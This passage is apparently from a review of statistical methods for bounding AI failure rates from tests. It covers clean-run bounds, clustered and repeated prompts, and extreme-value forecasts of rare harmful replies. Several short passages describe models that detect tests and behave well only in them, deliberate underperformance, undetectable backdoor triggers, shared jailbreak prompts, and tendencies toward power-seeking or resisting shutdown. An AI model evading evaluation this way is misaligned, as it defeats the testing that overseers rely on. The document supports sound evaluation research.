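Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how many more tests this caution requires. With a uniform prior, 4,602 tests without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will also be free of failures, a 90% chance for the next 500 and an 82% chance for the next 1,000. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000,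 and above one in 10,000. With the worst prior that fits those probabilities, the system needs 46,861 tests without a failure for the same 99% chance, about ten times as many.

Priors matter even more if the system might be perfect. Consider three assessors who see the same 10,000 clean tests and want to know the chance of a billion clean uses:

- An assessor with a uniform prior puts it at about 1 in 100,000.
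- An assessor who began with a 50% chance that the system never fails, and spread the rest uniformly, puts it at 99.99%.
- An assessor who began with the same 50% but assumes the worst about the rest puts it at barely more than 50%.

The cautious assessor learns almost nothing from the tests because the failure rate might be one in ten million. A system with that rate would have a 99.9% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, yet would fail about a hundred times in a billion uses. For a small program, it may be reasonable to assume a real chance that it never fails. That assumption is much harder to defend for a language model that picks its words partly at random, because almost any reply then has some chance of appearing.

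Littlewood and Strigini looked at where a strong prior might come from. After only 1,000 hours of testing, an engineer can claim a median of a million hours before the first failure only if the engineer more or less believed that figure from the start. A good track record helps less than people might expect. If a development method has produced n safe systems in n attempts, and the engineer began with a uniform prior for its success rate, the chance that the next system is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has an 8% chance of falling short. Even that assumes the new system is similar enough to the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects.

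Developers can also release a system in stages and add the clean uses from each stage to the record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on this approach for self-driving cars. If each stage must have a 99% chance of no failure, then under a uniform prior it can be about 1% as long as the record so far. Doubling the record takes about 70 such stages, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is again about one half. Releasing in stages doesn't improve that chance, but if a failure occurs, developers can stop before most users are exposed to it.

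### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A team that fixes its budget in advance may keep testing long after the answer is clear. Sequential tests avoid this by updating the likelihood ratio after every trial and stopping when it crosses a threshold. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) describes a version that declares a machine unsafe once the ratio is high enough. Because each trial has only two outcomes, this rule is equivalent to capping the number of bad outcomes the testers will accept at each point in the run.

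Suppose a team is testing whether a failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Each failure doubles the odds of the higher rate, and each clean test lowers them by about 0.05%. Starting from even odds, the team can keep the chance of error near 5% in either direction by stopping when the odds reach 19 or 1/19. With no failures, they reach 1/19 after about 5,900 tests, and each failure adds about 1,400 tests to that number. The team sets these limits beforehand, so it doesn't get the unfair second chance it would get by extending a fixed run after a bad result.

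In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this method to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They start by assuming that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate, and reject that assumption only if the results would be sufficiently unlikely under it. When the capability is absent, their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. They also find that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims based on them.

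Sequential testing is still subject to the rule of three. Any procedure that declares a model safe after fewer than about 3/p clean tests has a more than 5% chance of accepting a model whose failure rate is exactly p. Sequential testing saves trials compared with fixed tests that are longer than this minimum, usually because those tests allow for a few failures.

Testing for several dangers at once requires more tests for each one. If a team checks ten capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them, the simplest correction, included in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper, allows a 0.5% chance for each. The minimum number of clean tests per capability then rises from 3/p to 5.3/p.

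### When tests differ from use

Every calculation so far has assumed that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, a clean run still bounds the hit rate q but not the failure rate p. Kaur proves this with a set of cases that almost never appears in the tests but makes up almost all of real use. If a system fails on every case in the set, the tests will probably still be clean, but the system will fail nearly every time someone uses it. To rule this out, testers need a linking assumption, which limits how far real use can differ from the tests.

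The simplest way to link the failure rate in use, p, to the failure rate in the tests, q, is to assume that no case is more than c times as likely in use as in the tests. Then p can't exceed c × q, and the upper bound on p after a clean run rises from 3/n to 3c/n. If c is 10, the upper bound after 10,000 clean tests is 0.3% rather than 0.03%. Testers who design the sampler and know both distributions can calculate the ratio for each case and correct for it, but those who take prompts from an existing benchmark usually can't.

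Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A customer in a snowy region might drive in snow on nearly every trip. The average failure rate across all customers could be low while that customer's rate is high, so even a good estimate of p may not apply to a particular user.

Srivastava also calculates how wrong an estimate of risk can be. Suppose a condition appears in one test out of 100,000 but in a tenth of uses, and a system either always fails in that condition or never does, so its true failure rate is either 10% or zero. A run of 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of never including the condition, in which case the results can't distinguish the two systems. By Srivastava's formula, no method of estimating the failure rate from such tests can have an average error below 2.3 percentage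 points for both systems.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of ordinary chats. Kaur scored similarity in two ways, by the words used and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries.

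This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which few people expected them to do. It doesn't show how far they are from real attacks, because Kaur had no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Testers also can't convert a similarity score into the ratio c, because two prompts could use very different words and provoke the same failure, or differ by one word and get opposite results.

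Even if the test prompts come from real traffic, a run with no failures may not predict the failure rate in later use, because some users look for failures. Suppose one message in a million makes a model write something dangerous, until someone finds a prompt that works and posts it online. If one message in 1,000 then uses that prompt, the failure rate rises about a thousandfold although the model is unchanged. A clean run on last month's traffic is weak evidence that such a rise won't happen. A failed attack by skilled testers is better evidence, provided they try at least as hard as the users will and have shown that their methods can find a known failure.

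A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. If an unsafe model normally fails once in 1,000 uses, but recognizes 99% of tests and behaves well in those, its failure rate in testing is one in 100,000. The testers would need about 300,000 tests instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it. If it recognizes every test, no number of tests will distinguish it from a safe model. A positive control won't reveal this if the reference model doesn't change its behavior in the same way.

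In the worst case, testers can't avoid missing a failure by choosing better inputs. Srivastava shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could build a model with a secret trigger that no efficient tester could find from inputs and outputs alone. The proof covers deliberately constructed models, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind based this argument partly on the model's poor results on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.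 They found moderate support for the claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

The reviewers chose not to publish likelihood ratios. They considered the probabilities too subjective, and the tests overlapped too much to count as independent evidence.

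## Correlated tests and repeated sampling of the same prompt

Many benchmark prompts come from a small number of templates. A team might write "How can I buy [substance] without a license?" and fill the gap with 25 substances. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so 25 such refusals are weaker evidence than refusals of 25 unrelated requests. The same is true of several questions about one passage of text or several runs of one prompt.

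### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of tests that tend to pass or fail together a cluster. Suppose each cluster has m tests, and let r be the correlation between the results of any two tests in the same cluster. At r = 0 the tests are independent, and at r = 1 they always agree. Correlation makes the observed failure rate vary more from one run to the next, and its variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

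design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tests that would measure the failure rate equally precisely. For clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, Kaur gets a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of tests. A benchmark of 3,000 prompts clustered this way is as precise as 882 independent prompts.

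Adding tests to the same cluster has a limited benefit, because the cluster's effective size, m/(1 + (m − 1)r), approaches 1/r as m grows but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, a template is never worth more than ten independent tests, however many versions the team writes. The limit can be much lower. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times each, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

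The amount by which correlation reduces the effective sample size varies widely across real evaluations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.26, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions share each underlying rule. Their correlation was about 0.9, so the benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, so the effective number of questions was about a ninth of the actual number.

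### Clean runs with correlated tests

Putting the effective sample size into the miss formula can give the wrong answer, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the chance of a clean run depends on how likely all the tests in a cluster are to pass. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound also requires a whole number of independent trials, and the effective sample size usually isn't one. Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model.

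This model gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average failure rate is p = α/(α + β), and the correlation is r = 1/(α + β + 1). The probability that all m tests in a cluster pass is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next test passes if all the earlier ones did. The factors rise toward 1 because every pass makes it more likely that the cluster is safe. The miss probability is the product of these factors raised to the power of the number of clusters.

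Suppose a team writes 25 versions of each of 120 templates, the correlation is 0.1 and the failure rate is 0.1%. The three methods give quite different answers:

| Method | Miss probability | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 3,000 tests as independent | 5% | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial model | 23% | 0.20% |
| Put the effective size (882) into the miss formula | 41% | 0.34% |

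The shortcut is too pessimistic here, but the beta-binomial answer also depends on an assumption about how failure rates vary between templates. If 1% of templates fail one time in ten and the rest never fail, the average and the correlation are almost the same as before, but the miss probability is 33%.

Testers also need a value for r, but they can't estimate it from a clean run, because without any failures the data don't show whether tests fail together. Miller's adjusted standard error is zero in that case, as is the ordinary one. Testers can estimate r from an earlier version of the system that did fail, or from milder failures, but severe failures may cluster differently. The safest choice is r = 1, which counts each template as one test. A clean run on 120 independently chosen templates then bounds the failure rate at 2.5% instead of 0.1%.

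*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares several methods for estimating intervals on simulated benchmarks with clustered questions. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. The test favored that model because the simulated data came from the same kind of distribution that the model assumes. The true rates were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas the rates of severe failures are close to zero.

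### Failures that come in streaks

Tests can also be correlated because one follows another. The inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, so a stream of sensor readings that enters such a region may cause several failures in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance that n consecutive tests are all clean is then

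(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals p, a failure doesn't make the next one any more likely, and the expression reduces to the ordinary miss formula. If λ is 0.9, failures come in streaks of ten on average. Because the failure rate is unchanged, streaks begin about a tenth as often as single failures would. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 consecutive tests, this raises the miss probability from 5% to 74%.

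Salako and Zhao applied their method to a safety system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The assumption is more reasonable if the system returns to a fresh state between tests. In simulated driving, for example, a team could restart the car in a newly sampled scene each time instead of cutting one long drive into many short tests.

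### More prompts or more repeats

Testers with a budget of n runs have to decide how many different prompts to try and how many times to run each one. Suppose they draw k prompts independently from the use distribution P and run each m times, so that n = km. Each run of prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, and the overall failure rate p is the average of pᵢ over P.

For a given prompt, the runs are independent, so all m of them pass with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ. The testers don't know which prompts they will draw, so the chance that a randomly drawn prompt passes every time is the average of this quantity over P, written E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵐ]. A miss requires all k prompts to pass:

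miss probability = (E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵐ])ᵏ.

Suppose 1% of prompts fail one time in ten, the rest never fail, and the team has a budget of 3,000 runs. The overall failure rate is then 0.1%.

| Prompts (k) | Runs of each (m) | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 300 | 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 100 | 74% |

Each plan produces three failures on average. But a team that draws only 30 prompts has a 74% chance of drawing no risky ones, in which case it will see no failures however often it repeats the prompts. If it does draw a risky prompt, it will see about ten failures from that prompt alone.

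Trying more prompts is never worse, whatever the failure rates are. For m > 1, the curve xᵐ bends upward between 0 and 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵐ] ≥ (1 − p)ᵐ.

Raising both sides to the power k gives a miss probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the miss probability for n different prompts run once each. The two are equal only if every prompt has the same failure rate. Otherwise, a prompt that has already passed is more likely to be safe, so running it again is less likely to reveal a failure than running a new prompt.

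This result assumes that a new prompt uses no more of the budget than a repeat. Suppose writing and checking a prompt uses as much of the budget as ten runs. In the example above, a budget equivalent to 3,000 runs would then cover 272 prompts run once each, with a 76% chance of a miss, or 142 prompts run 11 times each, with a 38% chance. The result also assumes that prompts are independent draws, but 25 versions of one template may be little better than 25 runs of one prompt.

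### What repeats can measure

Repeats help testers find out which prompts are risky and how risky they are. In the example, a team that runs 3,000 prompts once each will typically see about three failures from three different prompts. It won't know whether those prompts fail every time or one time in a thousand. If it runs one of them 100 times and sees ten failures, it has a fairly good estimate of that prompt's failure rate.

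Running a prompt only a few times gives a poor estimate of its failure rate. If five runs all pass, the 95% upper bound on that rate is still 45%.

Repeats can also make an average score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller divides the variance of the score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers, and repeats reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Using the extra runs on new questions instead would reduce both parts.

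Some repeats can be worthwhile when the aim is a narrow confidence interval. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, split a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and used disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error. They tested this on programming problems, with 1,100 outputs for each model configuration. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. The method makes a measured average more precise, but doesn't make a team more likely to catch a rare failure.

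### Accelerated prompt stress testing

Engineers expose electronic parts to heat and vibration to make them fail sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this idea to language models by running the same prompts many times at several temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

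The main experiment used about 90 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. To imitate an ordinary benchmark, Broadwater ran each prompt three times at temperature 0. For the stress test, he then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For every model, fewer prompts passed all their runs in the stress test than in the three-run test. The estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt.

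The comparison between models depended heavily on what counted as a failure. At temperature 0, Gemma gave harmful replies 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about four. When Broadwater also counted failures to refuse, the ratio rose to eleven. Counting incoherent replies as well reduced it to 2.5, because they made up about 6% of GPT-OSS's replies.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) is a conference version of the study and gives the number of prompts as about 225. It reports that 81.7% of prompt-and-model pairs passed all three initial runs. A small number of pairs caused most of the failures, and several prompts failed all three times. The paper concludes that a few runs per prompt systematically underestimate the failure rate. That doesn't follow, because three runs and 100 runs of the same prompts give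 the same failure rate on average. More runs reduce the random error and reveal more of the prompts that can fail.

Running an individual prompt 20 to 50 times is also not enough to show that a model is safe on it. A model that fails on a prompt 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing all 50 runs.

Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 may add almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran each of its 225 items 30 times at that setting, and the answers to each item were nearly identical. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Broadwater saw replies vary at temperature 0, however, so testers should check how much their own system varies before using their test budget on repeats.

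### Choosing which prompts to run again

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* shows the difference between measuring a failure rate and finding the prompts that can fail. The researchers ran 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times each on two small models, then ran every prompt another 150 times as a separate sample.

| Result | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
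| Replies that failed, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Replies that failed, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five runs per prompt were enough to measure the overall rate, but they revealed only about half of the prompts that failed in the longer test for Qwen and fewer than a third for Gemma.

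Testing all 4,923 apparently safe Qwen prompts 150 times each takes about 740,000 runs. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, using only the results of the first five runs. They used it to rank apparently safe prompts that were not in its training data. In the top tenth of the Qwen ranking, 201 of 493 prompts later failed. A team that retested only this tenth would find 25.4% of the hidden failures, compared with 10% if it chose the same number of prompts at random. For Gemma, retesting the top tenth would find 18.7%.

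A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen. The top tenth of this ranking contained about 24% of the hidden failures. The researchers also tried their classifier on StrongREJECT, but each condition had only 2 to 21 hidden failures, too few for a firm conclusion.

The ranking helps a team decide where to look next, but a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking. Some of the hidden failures may also be false alarms from an automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000 would flag 14% of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 150 runs.

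Concentrating on some prompts can also leave others untested. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) examines a rule that keeps returning to prompts whose results are still unclear. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the rule reached only 26% of the prompts with a budget averaging one run per prompt, and it needed four times that budget to reach them all. The estimates for untested prompts came entirely from the prior. A team that mainly wants to catch at least one failure would do better to try untested prompts before repeating others.

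### What counts as one trial

When an attacker sends a model 100 messages, choosing each one after reading the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, not 100. The messages depend on one another and on the attacker's skill and overall plan, so if the plan is wrong for that model, most of the messages will fail for the same reason. To run a second trial, testers have to start again with a different attacker or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

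If ten such campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on a campaign's success rate is 26%. Counting the 1,000 messages as independent trials would give a bound of 0.3%, but on a quantity the testers didn't measure.

People can easily mistake the 2023 Claude 2 result, in which 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew at least one harmful reply, for the share of replies that were harmful. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported the number of prompts that failed. The share of harmful replies could have been anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts drew one harmful reply, to 1.2%, if all five replies to each were harmful. Anthropic said only that in one of the four cases the model went wrong in about half of its replies.

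Users receive individual replies, so the share of replies that fail is the rate to use for predicting harm in use. The share of prompts with at least one failure also depends on how many times the testers ran each prompt. With 50 replies per prompt instead of five, more than four prompts would probably have failed, even with the same model.

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and tests. None of the disclosures showed how strongly the tests were correlated.

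## How severe the unseen worst case may be

The failure rate doesn't show how bad the worst case in use will be. Testers who record severity as a number, such as speed at impact, can try to estimate the severity of that worst case from their results, even if it is more severe than anything in their tests.

### What the worst test result bounds

Choose a small share ε, and let the (1 − ε) quantile be the severity that a share ε of cases exceeds. If testers count those cases as the failure set, the miss formula shows that the worst of n independent tests exceeds the quantile with probability

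1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This holds for any severity on a continuous scale, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Nuclear engineers rely on this result when they simulate reactor accidents. Each simulation takes a lot of computing time, so they run a limited number with randomly varied inputs and record a quantity such as the peak temperature of the fuel. The usual standard in US licensing is 95% confidence that the reported value reaches the 95th percentile. The chance that every run stays below that percentile is 5.1% for 58 runs (0.95⁵⁸) and 4.8% for 59, so 59 runs are enough. Engineers call this Wilks's formula, after the statistician Samuel Wilks. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the formula's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

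As with failure rates, rarer severity levels need more runs. The level that one case in 100 exceeds takes 299 runs, and the level that one case in a million exceeds takes about 3 million.

Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the formula on distributions with known percentiles. For a normal distribution, the true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the limit from 59 runs was 2.313, or 41% higher. They warn that such limits may be overly conservative. This criticism is fair if the limit is used to estimate the 95th percentile, but the limit is still far below the worst case. On average, one new run in 60 will exceed the highest of 59 earlier ones. Engineers who can do 93 runs may report the second-highest result instead, which has the same guarantee and tends to be closer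 to the 95th percentile.

Pal and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that engineers who repeat the whole procedure may well get a higher limit the second time. With two batches of 59 runs, the chance is exactly one half, because the worst of all 118 runs is equally likely to be in either batch. By the same reasoning, the worst of N uses is more severe than the worst of n tests with probability

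N / (n + N).

For 10,000 tests and a billion uses, this is 99.999%. The testers can be almost certain that they haven't seen the worst case.

Engineers have similar guarantees for models of robots. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) bounds the probability that a machine's future behavior falls outside the range that a fitted model allows. Such results limit how often a new case falls outside the observed range, but not by how much.

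### Why samples cannot bound expected harm

Suppose an AI agent makes payments for a company. It usually loses a few dollars at most, but one payment in a million loses $1 billion. Those rare payments add $1,000 (10⁹ × 10⁻⁶) to the average loss per payment, but 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of including none of them. In that case, the testers would report an average loss of at most a few dollars, with a narrow confidence interval.

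A better statistical method can't solve this. Suppose a method almost always gives an upper bound on the average loss of at most B dollars for some harmless agent. Now change the agent so that one payment in a million loses L dollars. In 99% of runs of 10,000 tests, the results will look the same as before, so the method will still usually give a bound of at most B. But the average loss is now at least L/1,000,000, which is greater than B if L is more than a million times B, and L can be that large if losses have no ceiling.

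If severity can't exceed a known ceiling M, testers can bound the average. When no test exceeds t, the rule of three limits the share of cases above t to about 3/n, so the average is at most about

t + 3(M − t)/n.

If the company's bank allows losses of up to $1 billion, and none of 10,000 test payments lost more than $10, the upper bound on the average loss is about $300,000 per payment. If the bank refuses any payment over $10,000, the same tests give a bound of about $13. Without that limit, the testers would need about a billion tests with no loss over $10 to get the same bound.

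The ceiling has to apply to the harm itself. A harm score capped at 1 has a bounded average, but an embarrassing reply and a catastrophic one may get the same score.

### How much the tail matters

If severity has no low ceiling, then to draw conclusions about the worst case, testers have to make assumptions about the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the most severe cases. In each row below, one case in 10,000 has a severity above 10.

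| Shape of the distribution | Severity that one case in a billion exceeds |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 up to a ceiling | 10.001 |
| Normal, with mean 0 | 16 |
| Exponential | 22.5 |
| Pareto, where the share of cases above s falls as 1/s² | 3,162 |

A team with 10,000 tests would expect to see about one case above 10, which is too little evidence to tell how the distribution continues beyond 10.

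In extreme value theory, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three forms as the number of draws grows. This holds for most distributions used in practice. Normal and exponential distributions lead to the Gumbel form, Pareto distributions to the Fréchet form, and distributions with a ceiling, such as the uniform, to the reverse Weibull form. A team that knows which form applies can use its highest test results to estimate levels that no test reached.

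### Fitting a line to the highest scores

Jones and colleagues apply this idea to language models and assume the Gumbel form. They use each query's failure probability, pᵢ, instead of harm, and call it the query's elicitation probability. Developers can calculate it from the model's word probabilities or estimate it by sampling many replies. A query can have a pᵢ of one in 10,000 even if every reply the testers saw was harmless, so they can still learn about risk from a test with no failures.

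The forecast has four steps:

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ). A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.
2. Take the ten highest scores from the n tests. Estimate that a share i/(n + 1) of all queries would score above the i-th highest.
3. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten points. The slope, a, is negative.
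4. To forecast the highest score in N queries, find the score that one query in N exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/N gives ψ = −(ln N + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from the Gumbel assumption, under which the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. The reason for taking two logarithms is more speculative. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error tends to fall along a straight line. Jones and colleagues suggest that picking the worst of more queries is a similar optimization. This is only an analogy, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it works.

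Suppose a team runs 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts the one-in-100 query at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query at 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.405 to the score, which divides the exponent of the probability by 1.5:

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Its probability of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ |
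| 1,000 (tested) | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 45% |

The team would conclude that at least one query in a billion will probably get a bad reply almost half the time, although no tested query got one more than about once in 10,000 attempts. But the forecast is sensitive to small differences in the data. If the one-in-100 query had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for a billion queries would drop from 45% to 9%.

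### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated the probability that each query would make a Claude model produce a particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

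Forecasts from a line fitted to the ten highest scores were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

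For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The line underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

A model can give away dangerous information in many different words, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of misuse. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those with a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the tests as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. In some trials, no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later one did. Developers would most want a warning in these cases, and the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of them.

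The researchers also tested whether ordinary instructions could lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which tell a model what its job is, and combined them with 107 multiple-choice questions. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, while the normal curve's forecast was off by 0.12. The advantage was smaller when no tested prompt had pushed that probability above one half, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. For averages over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

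In all these experiments, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the smaller one, and both came from the same source. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects to receive a billion has to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues point out that this is only a little further on a logarithmic scale, but the linear trend may change or stop holding anywhere in that range.

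### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others, they find that

forecast − actual highest score = rank noise + curvature − occupancy.

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, rank noise still causes errors in the forecast. The method assumes that the highest of 1,000 test scores is about a one-in-1,000 score, but by chance it may be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 score, and extending the line to rarer scores magnifies the error. With 44 tests, 891 later queries and a line fitted through ten scores, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging how rare a score is by a factor of about 25. No change to the forecasting method could reduce the mean squared error by more than about half.

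The method also makes the line rise too fast on average. If the tail is perfectly straight and there are 100 times as many uses as tests, the average forecast is as high as the worst score expected from 4.6 times that many uses. This bias grows the further the line is extrapolated. It may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates, and why the overestimates grew in their longer forecasts.

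Curvature error comes from fitting a straight line to a tail that bends. The forecast is too high if scores level off among rarer queries and too low if they climb ever faster. The direction of the error can change with the number of test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a small model would start its reply with an offensive word, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Forecasts for a set ten times larger were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, but too high with 5,000 and 25,000.

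The occupancy term applies when use includes a rare, risky kind of input that the tests happen to lack. If this kind makes up a share ε of inputs, the chance that it is absent from n tests but present in N uses is

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

If one input in a million is of a rare kind, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of including none of that kind, while a billion uses will include about 1,000. A forecast of the worst score based on those tests then describes only the common kinds of input, and it will be too low if the rare kind scores higher. If scores on common inputs are only weakly related to scores on the rare kind, no method can predict the rare scores from the common ones.

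### Real prompts and a password game

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on eleven language models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset and again measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They made forecasts from 44 prompts, with 200 random draws for each size of the larger set.

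For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some sizes. At the size where the forecast was furthest off for each model, the actual highest probability was typically between 5 times the forecast (Gemma 3 1B) and 246 times (Gemma 3 27B). Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. These factors exaggerate the usual error because they come from the worst size for each model, and 44 prompts is a very small test. But it is worrying that the forecasts were too low, because developers need to forecast how models respond to real prompts. One model generated all the queries about dangerous substances from one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than real prompts are.

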